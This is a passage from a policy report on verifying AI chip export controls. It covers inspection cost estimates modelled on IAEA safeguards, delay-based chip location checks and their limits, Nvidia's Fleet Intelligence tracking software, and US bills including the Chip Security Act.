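| Visits or sites | 2,900 inspections a year | 100 to 1,000 large data centres |
| Items examined a year | About 165,000 | 58,000 to 580,000 |
| Share of world output lost | 0.002% | 0.006% |

The IAEA's items are 25,000 seals and, by Baker's estimate, 140,000 items in nuclear inventories. He assumed that a violation would use 10,000 to 100,000 chips for a year and that inspectors wanted a 90 percent chance of catching it. He deliberately used a very high figure for the number of chips in the world, 2.5 billion. To estimate the economic loss, he assumed that chips produced all of the world's economic output and that each check put 100 chips out of use for a day. He concluded that chip inspections would cost less than IAEA inspections or roughly the same, by which he meant less than ten times as much. He warned that all these approximations were extremely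 rough.

Some changes since 2023 help inspectors. With 20.2 million chips, they would need only about 1,200 checks a year, by Baker's formula, to catch the example frontier run within its 100 days. But developers have also shown that they can do a lot with far fewer chips than Baker assumed. DeepSeek-V3's run used the equivalent of about 320 chips for a year. A 90 percent chance of catching 2,048 missing chips within 57 days would require about 145,000 checks a year, nearly the number of items the IAEA examined. That is still feasible by Baker's comparison, but it is more than a hundred times the work needed to catch the frontier run.

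Site visits have become a bigger problem for the same reason. If small clusters matter, inspectors have to consider the 10,000 to 30,000 data centres above 0.1 MW instead of about a thousand large ones. Visiting 10,000 sites once a year would take more than three times as many inspections as the IAEA did.

The comparison also depends on states letting inspectors in, and China has no treaty obligation to do so for chips. BIS carried out about 1,000 checks on exported goods in 49 countries in 2021, according to Grunewald and Aird. In China, only 35 percent of BIS visits between 2005 and 2007 took place within the agreed time.

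The IAEA's record suggests that good accounting changes how states cheat. Baker found no case of a state trying to divert a significant quantity from a facility under comprehensive safeguards. States that wanted to cheat built undeclared facilities, which the IAEA usually learned about from intelligence agencies. A chip register might similarly discourage owners from removing registered chips and lead smugglers to look for chips that had never been registered.

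### Can a chip show where it is?

If chips could report their location, inspectors could check all of them instead of a sample. Satellite navigation doesn't work well for this because its signals are weak indoors and easy to fake. Most proposals instead measure how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip an unpredictable number. The chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Then

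maximum distance = signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Signals travel about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies to a server within 10 milliseconds is at most 1,000 km away. Even if the signals travelled at the full speed of light, the limit would be 1,500 km. Singapore is nearly 2,000 km from Hainan, the nearest Chinese province, so a chip that replied that quickly to a server in Singapore could not be in mainland China.

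Timing a chip's reply to a server can prove that the chip is nearby, because a smuggler can delay the reply but cannot make it travel faster than light. A slow reply doesn't prove that the chip is far away, since the network may just be busy. The method also works poorly close to a border. Hanoi is roughly 150 km from China, so a reply to a server there would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule China out, and ordinary network delays can use up that much time.

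The signature is meant to stop another computer from answering in the chip's place. Tee and Happel, in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, warn that someone with physical access to the chip might extract the key. A smuggler could then put the key in a cheap machine near the landmark server and send the chip to China. They propose identifying each chip by its small physical differences from other chips, and report up to 100 percent accuracy in small tests.

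The method also cannot detect a chip that is switched off. IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that the method reveals little during shipping and storage, and suggests following up anomalies with video or site inspections. If 1,000 chips in a register of 100,000 are not responding because of faults or maintenance, ten smuggled ones will not stand out until they have been unresponsive for much longer than the rest.

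CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (2026), by Feldgoise, Miller and Dohmen, is the most thorough recent assessment. They conclude that the best approach would be timed messages, backed by physical inspections to investigate leads, at a cost that is "feasible but non-trivial". They expect this to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but they think its shortcomings are significant and have received too little attention. They recommend letting companies try different methods before BIS requires one. They also recommend that a certified third party run the servers and that a single body be responsible for knowing where each chip belongs, even after it changes hands.

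### Nvidia's software and the industry's objections

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, introduced in December 2025 as a tool for managing data centres, already does part of this. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) describes a program that customers install on their servers to send data on the chips to a service that Nvidia runs. For Blackwell and newer chips, it can also confirm cryptographically that the hardware is genuine. The software does not offer that check for H100s and H200s, which make up much of the restricted stock.

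The software was voluntary at first. In early November 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cited a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia now had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Their chips' locations will be available for US government audits, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia to expand national security, export control compliance*.

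Fleet Intelligence covers a little over 100,000 chips so far, at most about half a percent of those Nvidia says are in service. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not announced penalties for customers who fail to comply. Servers that a smuggler diverts before installing the program would not appear in its data, so its value depends on somebody noticing which chips were never enrolled. The program also doesn't show who is using a chip, which the November rule on remote access requires exporters to find out.

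The announcement is hard to reconcile with the industry's earlier position. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed mandatory tracking as untested and possibly unworkable. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026) cites Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who sponsors the tracking bill. He says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips, though they put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not confirm this.

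The ability to track chips doesn't prove that tracking is secure or worth its cost, so the association may have been right to call the requirements untested. Critics also object on privacy grounds and fear that the software could become spyware. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, replies that location checks would not reveal what a chip is calculating and that Nvidia already collects more sensitive data from its customers.

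### The bills in Congress

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. It covers advanced AI chips and the computers that contain them, and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. By November the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

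The same bill contained two other measures. The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as powerful as Blackwells for at least 18 months and restrict remote access to advanced chips abroad. The Match Act concerns the machines that make chips. Both limit the type of product rather than the number sold. So did a bill that the House committee approved 42 to 2 in January. According to Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026), that bill sets one level of chip power for requiring a licence and another for banning exports to countries of concern.

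On 3 December Senator Tim Scott agreed to include all three measures in the final defence package. Eastland, a reporter for Bloomberg, writes that Scott's was the last approval the negotiators needed. Congress still had to pass the package, but the measures' chances were good because it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Nvidia had successfully lobbied against another chip measure, the Gain AI Act, during the previous year's negotiations.

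The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced chips sent abroad. It has no minimum count, so its threshold is effectively one chip. Its effect will depend on which method the department accepts. Infobae lists site inspections, sworn statements from companies and signals from the chips themselves as possible methods. A sworn statement costs almost nothing, but a company that is already lying to its supplier can also lie in the statement.

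Even a reliable signal would only show that a chip had reached China, and the Act would not let anyone switch the chip off. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require operators to have a licence and each advanced chip to verify that licence before connecting.
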